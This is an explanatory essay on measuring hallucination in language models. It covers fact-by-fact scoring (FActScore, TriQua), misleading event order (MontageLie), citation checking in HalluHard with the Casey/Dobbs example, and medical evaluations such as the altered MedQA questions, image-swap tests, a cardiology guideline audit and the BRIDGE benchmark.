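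They therefore test a claim by writing the fullest version of it they can, searching for evidence on each version separately, and checking whether the verdicts agree. Matching verdicts can still be misleading. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" might come from a sentence about Stephen Miller, the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, but a checker could approve it after finding a building architect named John Miller.

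Claimify, the extraction tool that Metropolitansky and Larson built, leaves out any sentence whose meaning it can't determine from the surrounding text. This is a sensible way to avoid checking the wrong claim, but when the tool is used to score a model, sentences too vague to interpret don't lower its score.

A newer method, *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026), is meant to keep the context without putting it all in one long claim. One example is the statement that, as of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding its overseas departments. The system stores "France has a population of 64.5 million" as the core and attaches the date and the exclusion as separate qualifiers. The checker reads all three together but scores each separately. If only the date is wrong, the statement gets two points out of three.

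On 157 of the original FActScore biographies, TriQua's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.89 to 0.91, depending on the model that ran it. Two older methods did nearly as well, at 0.86 to 0.90 and 0.88 to 0.89. But each human score was the share of a biography's atomic facts that were supported, so a close match with these scores is no evidence that a method would catch a mixed-up biography.

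Partial credit can also understate an error when the answer depends on context. Suppose a model writes that metformin is suitable for adults with type 2 diabetes who have an eGFR of 25. US labelling supports metformin for adults with type 2 diabetes, but not at that eGFR. The claim could earn half marks even though the error could hurt the patient.

### True events in the wrong order

Adding context to individual claims doesn't reveal a false connection between them. Chiang and Lee give the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true and refer to the right city and mountain. The "because" is false, but neither FActScore nor D-FActScore checks it.

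The order of events can mislead in the same way. A summary might report that a doctor prescribed metformin and that the patient's eGFR fell to 22. The prescription may have been reasonable if it came before the drop, but it was a mistake if it came after.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of such texts named after the film technique of creating new meaning by rearranging scenes. In the paper's opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and later she goes out with John. The false version includes only events that happened, but it puts the outing first, so that the outing seems to have provoked the violence.

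They started with 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books, each paired with its source text. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did the writing in these steps:

1. It split each correct summary into a list of events in the order they happened.
2. A program shuffled the list by a controlled amount, which Zheng and colleagues measured as the share of all pairs of events that were now in the wrong order. This was 80–90% for the "easy" lies and only 5–15% for the "extreme" ones. With ten events there are 45 pairs, so an extreme lie would reverse between three and six of them.
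3. The model wrote a new summary from the shuffled list, adding one event at a time, as if each followed the last.
4. It also rewrote the true and false summaries in other narrative styles, such as flashback. A grader therefore couldn't succeed just by rejecting any text that told events out of sequence.

Two annotators checked 200 of the lies. At every difficulty level, they judged that at least 96% changed the story's meaning and that at least 98% left the individual events intact.

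Zheng and colleagues then tested whether automatic graders scored the true summaries higher than the false ones. Their measure, AUC-ROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect grader gets 100%.

| Grader | What it compares with the source | Easy | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
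| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Atomic facts | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |
| AlignScore | Sentences | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| ROUGE-2 | Overlapping word pairs | 54.6% | 54.6% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | Whole text | 65.8% | 59.2% | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | Atomic facts and their order | 69.1% | 57.9% | 65.3% |

FActScore did no better than guessing. The most informative comparison is with GPT-4o-mini reading the whole text, because both methods used the same model to check it. Splitting the text into facts lowered the model's score by almost 14 points.

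DoveScore is Zheng and colleagues' own remedy. It separates events from descriptions, checks both, and then compares the order of the correct events in the text with their order in the source:

score = α · E · O + (1 − α) · D,

where E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that are correct, O is the agreement in order, and α is the proportion of facts that are events. Because O multiplies E, a text that fully reverses its events earns nothing for them. This is a large improvement on FActScore but only one point better than having the model read the whole text, and on the extreme lies it did slightly worse.

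None of these graders was good, but all the models were small or are now old. In the Qwen3 family, the average rose from 50.9% for the smallest model to 63.5% for the largest, so a current frontier model might do considerably better. Because GPT-4o-mini wrote every lie, the texts may also differ from misleading summaries that arise naturally.

In principle, "Amy's outing came before the violence" seems to be an atomic fact too, one that the extraction step failed to list. But 20 events have 190 pairs, and the text states few of those relations outright, so someone would have to decide which of the others a reader would infer. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) notes that most work on long answers still represents them as flat lists of independent facts, which can't express order or grouping.

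A shuffled story usually matches no real case, so it isn't a contextual error in the strict sense. Like the Hanley biography, it gets past the grader because each fact passes when checked separately.

### When fact-by-fact scoring works

The case for FActScore is still strong where the main problem is invented facts. The early ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, a drop too large for shared names to explain. The method also identifies which facts are wrong, which a single score for the whole text does not. Annotators agreed on the labels 88% to 96% of the time.

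The method can also be automated cheaply. Human checking cost about $4 per biography. The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the average score from human checking for each model, so Min and colleagues could score 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand. The automatic versions were less reliable on individual facts, and the best version depended on which model had written the text.

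Splitting up the text may not be worthwhile for short claims. When Liu, Thoma and Rettinger supplied the evidence with each claim, a model that checked the claim whole scored 86.2 on F1, a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms, compared with 85.9 for TriQua. With a smaller model, checking the claim whole scored 87.6 and TriQua scored 83.5. Splitting makes more sense for a long text, because a reader learns very little from one verdict on 30 facts.

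Developers still use FActScore. In 2025, OpenAI reported that the "thinking" version of GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 1.0% on the test with web browsing, compared with 5.7% for the older o3. Without browsing, it reported a rate of 3.7% for GPT-5. These figures are impressive, but the people in the original FActScore set weren't chosen for having common names, so the test gives a model few chances to confuse people who share a name. As models invent fewer facts, errors that wrongly combine true facts may make up more of those that remain.

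The share of claims that are wrong can also understate how many readers get a bad answer. In a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI found that 12.7% of o3's claims were incorrect, while 22.0% of its responses contained at least one major incorrect claim. For GPT-5's thinking version, the two figures were close, at 4.5% and 4.8%.

Much of the weakness comes from what the grader accepts as a source. If the source is all of Wikipedia, a claim about Dick Hanley can pass if it is true of anyone with that name. If the source is one patient's record, a blood result from another patient's record has no support and counts as an error under the ordinary FActScore formula. Checking advice also requires including the details of the case in the claim. "Metformin is a usual first drug for type 2 diabetes" passes a check against the guidelines, but "metformin is suitable for this patient, whose eGFR is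 22" does not.

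## Does a real citation show that a claim is supported?

When a model cites a source for each claim, a grader can open that source instead of searching all of Wikipedia for support. But the source may not exist, it may not contain what the model attributes to it, or it may have no bearing on the case in question. Invented sources are the easiest of these failures to find, so people can mistake a fall in their number for a fall in hallucination generally.

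### A real ruling that no longer applies

Suppose somebody asks a model today whether the US Constitution allows a state to ban abortion after fifteen weeks of pregnancy. The model says no and cites *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, 505 U.S. 833, a Supreme Court ruling from 1992. A careful reader would check three things:

- Existence: is there a ruling with that name, volume, page and year? There is.
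- Content grounding: does the source say what the model claims it says? It does. The Court held that a state may not ban abortion before a fetus could survive outside the womb, which is well after fifteen weeks.
- Applicability: does the ruling govern this case? It doesn't. In June 2022 the Court overruled *Casey* in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* and upheld a fifteen-week ban in Mississippi.

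The answer would have been right in 2021, so it is a contextual error that depends on the date. Place can matter in the same way. A ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California binds federal trial judges there but not in Texas, which a different appeals court covers.

Reading *Casey* closely would not reveal the problem, because the opinion was written in 1992 and overruled in 2022. Lawyers rely on services called citators, which list later decisions that cite a ruling and flag any that overruled it. A grader would need something similar, and would also need to know the date and place the user is asking about. It would need the same kind of information to catch a model that accurately quotes the outdated creatinine limit from metformin's old US label.

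### What "hallucination-free" meant in legal research

In 2023, companies that sell legal research software began to advertise tools that search a database of legal documents and then write an answer from what they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Casetext spoke of "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), a preregistered study, tested such claims. LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

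They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or "misgrounded", meaning that the source it cited didn't support it. This explains how a company could advertise reliable citations and still do badly. A tool that links only to rulings in its own database will rarely cite one that doesn't exist, but it can still misdescribe a ruling or choose one that doesn't apply.

The products have changed since 2024, so these rates don't measure how the tools perform now. But the study's questions are still in use, because a newer benchmark took most of its legal items from them.

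### How HalluHard checks a citation

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) built that benchmark, *HalluHard*, from 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from those with between 5 and 30, since models tend to do worse on obscure material.

Each question starts a conversation. After the model answers, a second model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, then another, so the model under test gives three answers. Outside programming, every question comes with an instruction to cite a source wherever the answer relies on one. The grading then has four steps:

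1. A model extracts claims that attribute some particular content to a particular source. It skips sources that the answer merely lists, and it skips expressions of doubt.
2. For each claim, a model searches the web in up to five rounds and stops when it judges the evidence sufficient.
3. A program downloads the most promising pages and PDFs and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
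4. A grader, GPT-5-mini, decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination.

The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number the grader could verify. To keep costs down, Fan and colleagues used only 100 questions from each of these three domains and sampled five claims per answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per model in each domain.

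In one of their examples, a model wrote that SimpleQA, a well-known set of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the right paper with accurate details. But the paper requires questions whose answers don't change over time. The grader is meant to catch this kind of error, whereas a program that only looked up the reference would have approved the claim.

The HalluHard grader downloads the full text of sources, which seems to help. It agreed with human annotators on content grounding for 87.9% of about 120 research claims, compared with 81.8% for SAFE, an older automatic checker that reads only search-engine snippets. The two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. In a separate check of 100 legal claims, a human accepted 86% of the grader's content verdicts. With that many disputed verdicts, grader error could explain a gap of two or three points between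 models, but probably not a gap of twenty.

The grader is also strict. It rejected one reference because the model gave the page range as 637–644 and the article ends on page 645. So some "reference failures" are small errors in citing real sources rather than invented sources. The grader fails a claim on content if the source supports only part of it, even if the rest is true. For example, one model cited a book by the psychologist Carol Dweck for advice on teaching physics. The book supported the general advice but not the sample questions the model had added, so the grader failed the whole claim.

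The grader can also err by approving a claim that the cited source doesn't support. In one case, a model cited a trademark ruling about the name "Fish-Fri" as support for a general rule on when puns count as descriptive. The grader approved the claim, but the human annotator found that the ruling contains no such general rule.

The programming questions are graded differently because code rarely cites anything. The grader checks the whole answer for packages, functions or installation commands that don't exist, and one mistake fails the answer. HalluHard's overall average therefore combines a share of claims in three domains with a share of answers in the fourth, which makes it harder to interpret than the results for each domain.

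HalluHard does not check applicability. The legal grader is told to confirm the court and jurisdiction, but only to make sure that the citation gives them correctly. It is not told to check whether a later court overruled the decision or whether the decision binds the court in question. A grader that searches the web might notice that *Casey* is no longer law, but a claim that describes *Casey* accurately meets both of the stated tests.

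This follows from how Fan and colleagues define hallucination. Like Bang and colleagues in HalluLens, they treat outdated training data as a separate kind of failure, and they also exclude errors in retrieval and reasoning. That is a reasonable way to isolate one ability, but it means that a low HalluHard score does not guarantee that the cited law is current. The omission is unfortunate because one of the four question types they took from the Stanford study concerns changes in the law, so the benchmark may well elicit these errors without counting them.

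### What web search improved

Fan and colleagues counted reference failures and content failures separately for two models on the research questions. With web search, Claude Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, reference failures fell from 28.1% to 6.4% and content failures from 73.8% to 51.6%.

These two kinds of failure overlap. If a source doesn't exist, the grader normally fails the claim on content as well, so part of the drop in content failures is just the drop in bad references counted again. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

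| Model, on research questions | Reference fails | Real source, unsupported claim | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2, search removed more than three quarters of the reference failures but barely changed the share of claims whose source was real but did not support them. More than half of the claims still failed, though someone who counted only bad references would conclude that search had nearly solved the problem. With search, the two models had similar rates of reference failure, at 6.4% and 7.0%, but GPT-5.2 attached unsupported claims to real sources twice as often.

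It would be unfair to conclude that search did nothing for GPT-5.2's content grounding. Search gave it many more real sources, and so more claims that could fail on content alone. The share of usable claims is a product of three factors:

usable = P(exists) × P(supports | exists) × P(applies | exists and supports).

Here P(exists) is the share of claims whose reference is real, and each later factor is a share of the claims that passed the checks before it. Search raised the middle factor from about 34% to 51% for GPT-5.2 and from 26% to 76% for Opus 4.5. With search, GPT-5.2's first two factors are 93.6% and 50.6%, which multiply to about 47%. HalluHard doesn't measure the last factor, so the usable share is at most about 47% if the grader's verdicts are right.

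Fan and colleagues point to the choice of sources as a reason for Opus's much larger gain. Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often, while GPT more often retrieved research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results. An encyclopedia page is easier to read and summarise correctly, but it may be a weaker source for a question about research. Some of Claude's lead could therefore come from citing easier material, and HalluHard gives no credit for citing better evidence.

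The benefit of search also varied by subject:

| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 Thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research questions | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming (share of answers) | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

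Search didn't help GPT-5.2 on legal cases, where its rate rose by two points, a change too small to mean much. In programming, search halved GPT-5.2's rate but slightly raised Claude's.

These models are all from 2025, and current ones probably do better. In the same tests, GPT-5.2 without thinking averaged 58.8%, compared with 71.8% for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. But a better average could again come mostly from fewer bad references, so it would be useful to have the separate figures for each new model.

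A model might pass a test of whether it recognises fake titles and still misdescribe real papers that few people have read. In a side experiment, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about artworks and papers, some obscure and some made up. Models were more likely to abstain on the made-up ones and to give false answers about the obscure ones. The researchers suspect that a model has usually seen traces of an obscure work, enough to encourage a guess, but nothing about an invented one.

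### Why later answers were worse

In the three domains with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues think models build on their own earlier mistakes, since each new answer takes the whole conversation as input. As evidence, they counted how many incorrect references in first answers to research questions reappeared later. GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of 166, or about 20%, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, or about 4%.

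Some bad references were repeated in later answers, but most were not, so repetition probably explains only part of the rise. The follow-up questions may also have been harder. The model that wrote them was told to be specific, and a specific question about a ruling or a paper calls for details that models are more likely to get wrong. Giving the tested model a corrected first answer and then asking the same follow-up would separate the two explanations.

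In programming, the rate fell over the conversation. These conversations tended to start with a broad request to build something and narrow to fixing one function, which left fewer opportunities to invent code.

A model could make a contextual error by settling on the wrong case early in a conversation. If its first answer relies on *Casey*, its answer to a follow-up about exceptions to the rule may be a detailed, well-cited account of law that is no longer in force. HalluHard's grader would check each citation against its source and could find nothing wrong.

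### Should the test allow search?

Researchers disagree about whether to let models search during hallucination tests. One argument against it is that search makes many tests too easy. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 with thinking and search answers 95.1% of the questions correctly, and about 3% of the answer key is wrong, so the test can barely distinguish between good models. Without search, the test measures the model's stored knowledge and whether its answers reflect the limits of that knowledge.

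Comparisons are also simpler without search. Fan and colleagues could test only two models with search, because their grader couldn't open the links that Google's search tool returned for Gemini, and the open-weight models had no built-in search. A score with search on also depends on the search engine and on which files the model can open. GPT-5.2's trouble with research papers may come as much from unreadable PDFs as from careless reading, although a model that can't open a paper shouldn't describe its contents as if it had read them.

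The argument for allowing search is that people increasingly use models that have it. Lawyers don't recite volume and page numbers from memory, so a test that demands exact citations without search partly measures a skill that nobody needs. For a researcher using Opus 4.5 with search, the relevant figure on research questions is 29.6%, rather than the 84% without search.

Some developers publish hallucination rates both with and without browsing. OpenAI did this for GPT-5's thinking version on LongFact, a set of prompts that ask for long factual answers. On the prompts about particular objects, such as people and places, the rate was 1.4% without browsing and 0.8% with it. On HalluHard's research questions, the same model without search had a rate of 87.3%. The topics explain part of this gap, since LongFact covers subjects that the web documents well. The benchmarks also use different standards.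 A LongFact claim passes if a search finds support for it anywhere, while a HalluHard claim has to match the source that the model named.

Publishing both scores seems right, because they measure different things. For contextual errors, though, the test with search is more useful. Search can return both *Casey* and *Dobbs*, and the test could then show which one the model relied on, provided the grader marks down an answer based on an overruled decision.

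## Why can a model pass medical exams and give advice that is wrong for the patient?

Medical advice, like a citation of *Casey*, can be accurate but not applicable, and exam scores are a poor indicator of this. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports how four models from 2025 did on 793 questions from Japan's national medical examination. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 97.2% correctly, GPT-5 96.3%, Claude Opus 4.1 96.1% and Grok-4 95.6%.

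An examiner does much of a doctor's work in advance by including the facts about the patient that determine the answer, and often by listing that answer among a few options. In a clinic, the deciding detail may be deep in the notes or missing from them, and nobody supplies the options. A high exam score is good evidence that a model knows the medicine, but weaker evidence that it would notice what makes one patient different from the next.

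### Advice that suits somebody else

In *Scaling medical AI across clinical contexts* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Li and colleagues extended the term "contextual error" to medical AI. They use it for answers that look appropriate given the medical record but fail because the model missed or misinterpreted something about the patient or the setting.

In one of their examples, a patient with a rare disease has both neurological and lung symptoms, and sees a neurologist and a lung specialist. Each considers causes within their own field, and neither looks for a single disease that would explain both sets of symptoms. The two referrals would be sensible for somebody with two unrelated problems. A model trained on data divided by specialty can make the same mistake.

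The World Health Organization recommends isoniazid, an antibiotic that can prevent tuberculosis, for people with HIV in places where tuberculosis is common, even if they don't have the active disease. Doctors still disagree about when to start it, partly because the risk of tuberculosis varies by region. A model that repeats the global recommendation could therefore give advice that is wrong for patients at a particular clinic.

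The right advice can also depend on the patient's circumstances. Suppose somebody arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms, having never followed up a referral to a cancer specialist. A reminder to book the appointment would help if they forgot, but it would do little if they live far from the clinic, have no childcare or can't take time off work. Medical records often leave out such details, so the model would have to ask. Models may do this poorly. Stanford Medicine (2026) describes research in which performance fell when models had to ask follow-up questions or manage incomplete information.

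Li and colleagues attribute these errors largely to training. A model may be trained on data from one hospital or population and then used in another, or it may be trained on literature and test questions that leave out the complications of real care. Developers can't retrain a model for every combination of specialty, place and population, so the paper argues for "context switching", in which a model adjusts its reasoning to the case as it answers.

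The proposed remedies cover data, model design and testing. Developers would build a library of example prompts for specific specialties and diseases, and work with local experts to collect records from many regions. Models would identify which kinds of data matter for a case, or a coordinating program would send each part of the problem to a specialised component. Testers would include combinations of data absent from the model's training, and score answers against local guidelines and practical results, such as whether patients kept their appointments.

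The paper is a perspective, an article that argues for a position. It doesn't measure an error rate or test whether context switching works. Such a test would be hard to write because whoever writes it would have to decide in advance which differences between places should change the answer. In another of the paper's examples, an international scoring system for organ function might give two similar patients different scores because they live in different countries. That is an error if the model is badly calibrated, but it may be correct if the disease is more common in one of the countries.

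### Exams with the familiar answer removed

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether models work out exam answers or recognise them. They took 100 questions from MedQA, a standard set of multiple-choice medical questions, and replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", leaving the patient descriptions and wrong options unchanged. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of the questions.

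All six models, which dated from 2024 and early 2025, did worse. DeepSeek-R1 went from 63 correct answers to 57, and o3-mini from 65 to 54. Both are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Accuracy fell by 26 to 38 percentage points for the other four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. Llama did worst, dropping from 55 correct answers to 29.

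Bedi and colleagues interpret the drop as evidence of pattern matching. Some of it may simply occur because exams often ask for the best option available, which could lead a model to settle for the second-best treatment when the best one is missing. The researchers also didn't give the altered questions to doctors, so we don't know how far human scores would have fallen. Even so, the wrong options in a medical exam are often diagnoses or treatments that suit a similar patient, so a model that picks one because the right answer is missing has made a contextual error.

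### Exams with a different image

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, altered questions that come with medical images, such as X-rays and photographs of skin. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, all released by the summer of 2025. The questions came from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. GPT-5's results were:

| Change to the questions | Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
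|---|---|---|---|
| Image removed, JAMA | 1,141 | 86.6% | 82.9% |
| Image removed, NEJM | 743 | 80.9% | 67.6% |
| Image removed, NEJM questions that need it | 175 | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| Options reordered, with the image | 175 | 66.3% | 70.9% |
| Options reordered, without the image | 175 | 37.7% | 32.0% |
| Image replaced by one that changes the right answer | 40 | 83.3% | 51.7% |

The small drop on the JAMA questions suggests that many of them can be answered from the text alone. The 175 NEJM questions are a better test because clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer them without the image. Random guessing would score 20%, but GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images. When Gu and colleagues also replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score fell to 20%. GPT-5 had apparently been associating the question with the familiar set of options, or recalling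 questions from its training data. GPT-4o scored only 3.4% without the images because it often declined to answer, which is the best response when the detail needed to answer is missing.

According to the paper's abstract, models change their answers after trivial changes to the prompt. This is fair for questions with missing images, but reordering the options made little difference when the images were included. GPT-5 scored 90.9% with the image and four irrelevant options, so it could use the images.

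The last row of the table is the closest to a test for contextual errors. The researchers kept the text of 40 questions and swapped in an image that made one of the wrong options right. Each original and its altered version form paired cases, two items that are alike except for one deciding detail. If a model is right on a share a of the originals and a share b of the altered versions, then

a + b − 1 ≤ share of pairs with both right ≤ min(a, b).

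For GPT-5, this puts the share between 35.0% and 51.7%, well below its score of 83.3% on the original questions. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose score fell from 80.8% to 47.5%, the share is between 28.3% and 47.5%. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, and 40 questions is a small sample. But a drop of more than 30 points is hard to dismiss, and testing on the original questions alone would not have revealed it.

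### Near misses in heart guidelines

Multiple-choice questions don't show what a model gets wrong when it writes its own answer. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, audited model-written answers claim by claim. They used 160 questions about four European Society of Cardiology guidelines published between 2021 and 2025. One hundred questions describe a patient from a published case report, and the other 60 ask about facts in the guidelines.

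The answers passed through a checking pipeline:

1. GPT-5.4 wrote six or seven sentences from memory, with an instruction not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, an older and smaller model, split the answer into claims. It labelled each one as a statement about the guideline or about the particular patient.
3. A search tool fetched five guideline passages for each claim about the guideline.
4. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether the passages supported the claim, refuted it or left it unsettled.
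5. GPT-5.4 rewrote the refuted claims, and the checking started again, for up to three rounds.

The researchers compared four versions of the search tool, not different models. The first searched large chunks of the guidelines, and the second searched smaller chunks. The third searched small chunks of the relevant guideline only, and the fourth searched only the relevant sections of that guideline. All four started from the same answers, and the researchers ran the whole experiment three times.

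Across all the runs, the checker flagged 606 claims in the first drafts as contradicting the guidelines. The researchers reviewed every flag by hand:

| Verdict on the flag | Flags | Share | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True hallucination | 284 | 46.9% | The claim contradicts the guideline |
| Checker error | 235 | 38.8% | The claim agrees with the guideline |
| Cross-source deviation | 50 | 8.3% | Another source supports the claim, and the guideline doesn't directly contradict it |
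| Version mismatch | 37 | 6.1% | The claim follows a different version of the guideline |

Anyone who trusted the checker would have counted about twice as many hallucinations as there were. Restricting the search to the relevant sections, instead of searching all the small chunks, raised the share of flags that were true hallucinations slightly, from 46.8% to 50.6%. Masimov and colleagues suggest that the restriction removed passages that matched the claim closely but came from the wrong context, so the checker may have been making contextual errors of its own.

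Many flags were repeats of the same claim. The 284 true hallucinations came down to 59 distinct ones, which a doctor confirmed and the researchers sorted by type:

- 25 gave a wrong numeric threshold, such as a cut-off or a dose.
- 14 got the strength or logic of a recommendation wrong, for example by saying that a treatment "is recommended" when the guideline says it "should be considered".
- 8 gave the wrong formal grade for a recommendation or its evidence.
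- 6 applied a correct statement to too broad or too narrow a group of patients.
- 6 cited a part of the guideline for something it doesn't contain.

The six errors about patient groups are clearly contextual errors, but probably not the only ones. Masimov and colleagues describe the typical mistake as "drift", in which the model gives a value from an older guideline, a nearby threshold or a similar class of patient. Giving a threshold that is right for a similar class of patient is also a contextual error, though the audit has no count of how many of the 25 arose this way. A version mismatch also counts as one under the definition used here if the model followed guidance that is now out of date.

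The audit also leaves out the most direct kind of contextual error, a wrong claim about the particular patient. In the questions about patients, the checker automatically skipped such claims because a general guideline can't confirm them. GPT-5.4 could have stated every threshold correctly and then wrongly concluded that the patient met them, and the checker would not have flagged it.

Small errors in a threshold matter because the threshold often decides who gets a treatment. Suppose the correct threshold is t, the model gives t′, and F(x) is the share of patients whose measurement is below x. The model then puts a share |F(t′) − F(t)| of patients in the wrong group. Two answers defined a type of rapid heart rhythm as starting at 175 beats per minute, while the guideline says 170. This error would misclassify a patient at 172 but not one at 190, so a few spot checks could easily miss it.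 The sentence containing the threshold also sounds right because only the number is wrong.

Misstating how strongly a treatment is recommended can do similar harm. "Should be considered" leaves more room than "is recommended" to weigh the treatment against the patient's other illnesses and wishes.

The checker had accepted both claims about 175 beats. The doctor found them while reviewing 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. The review found five errors, all near misses. After weighting the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, with a plausible range of 0.7% to 6.7%. That would be about 450 of the 14,274 accepted claims, so the checker may well have missed more errors than it caught.

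After the rewriting, 32 of the 1,920 final answers (1.7%) still contained a genuine error that the checker had flagged. This is a large improvement, but the figure excludes errors that the checker missed. The rewriting also introduced 17 of the 49 genuine errors in those 32 answers, sometimes by "correcting" a claim that had been right. One doctor did all the clinical reviewing, so a second reviewer might change some of these counts.

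### Reading real records

Before a model can use a deciding detail, it has to find it in the patient's notes, which are full of abbreviations and non-standard phrases. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 95 models, mostly from 2023 to 2025, using 87 tasks in nine languages. The tasks are based on real health records, case reports and online consultations, and include identifying symptoms in a note, predicting a diagnosis and assigning billing codes.

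Without worked examples in the prompt, the best overall score was 44.8 out of 100, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best scores varied widely by specialty:

| Specialty | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurology | 76.0 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Gastroenterology | 65.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Lung medicine | 62.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Paediatrics | 50.4 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Radiology | 49.8 | DeepSeek-R1 |
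| Critical care | 46.6 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Pharmacology | 39.7 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Oncology | 22.5 | Gemini 1.5 Pro |

The specialties have different tasks, which vary greatly in difficulty and in how they are scored, so a neurology score three times the cancer score doesn't mean that models understand neurology three times as well. The best model at judging whether one statement follows from another scored 87.6, while the best at assigning standard medical codes scored only 9.9. A specialty with more coding tasks would therefore have a lower score, even if the models understood its medicine equally well.

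The comparison with exams has the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 92 on questions from the US medical licensing exam and 44.2 on BRIDGE, but the exam score is the percentage of correct answers, while the BRIDGE score is an average of several different measures. Mass General Brigham's press release *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* (2026) pairs the 92 with 44.8 as if one model had earned both, but 44.8 is Gemini 2.5 Flash's score.

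Five worked examples in the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's score to 51.4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 43.8 to 55.5. Five examples can't teach a model much medicine, so part of the original shortfall probably came from answers that weren't in the form each task required. BRIDGE also left out some of the strongest models of its time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The benchmark shows that exam scores don't predict how well a model handles records, but it doesn't measure how often the resulting advice would be wrong for the patient.

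### General models and clinical tools on doctors' own questions

Many doctors now use AI tools built for medicine, such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer clinical questions from the medical literature. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues compared these two tools with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 in a paper published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. The general models did better on MedQA and on HealthBench, a set of health conversations that OpenAI created.

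Reviewers objected that the models might have seen both public tests in training, and that an OpenAI model had graded answers to an OpenAI benchmark. According to the *Peer Review File* (2026), the researchers responded by replacing the single grader with a panel of three models and adding a test based on real questions. They took 100 queries that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had put to an internal GPT system during routine care. Twelve doctors rated the answers on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the average scores were:

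| System | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 3.17 |

This is good evidence for the general models because the questions were real, the models were unlikely to have seen them in training, and all twelve doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools. But the systems didn't differ significantly in how often doctors flagged harmful content or hallucinations, and part of the gap came from presentation, since OpenEvidence averaged only 2.84 for clarity.

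One reviewer pointed out that the study still didn't compare the quality of citations or sort the errors by type. Citation quality matters because references are a large part of what the clinical tools offer, and the ratings didn't directly measure their value. A doctor who can open the source may notice that a trial excluded patients with kidney disease, even if the answer doesn't mention it.

The makers of both tools rejected the study, and OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. The company said the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had earlier sought access to its system for a competing product, according to Spichak's *Generalist Versus Specialist*. Oermann stood by the work and said the team had made the required disclosures.

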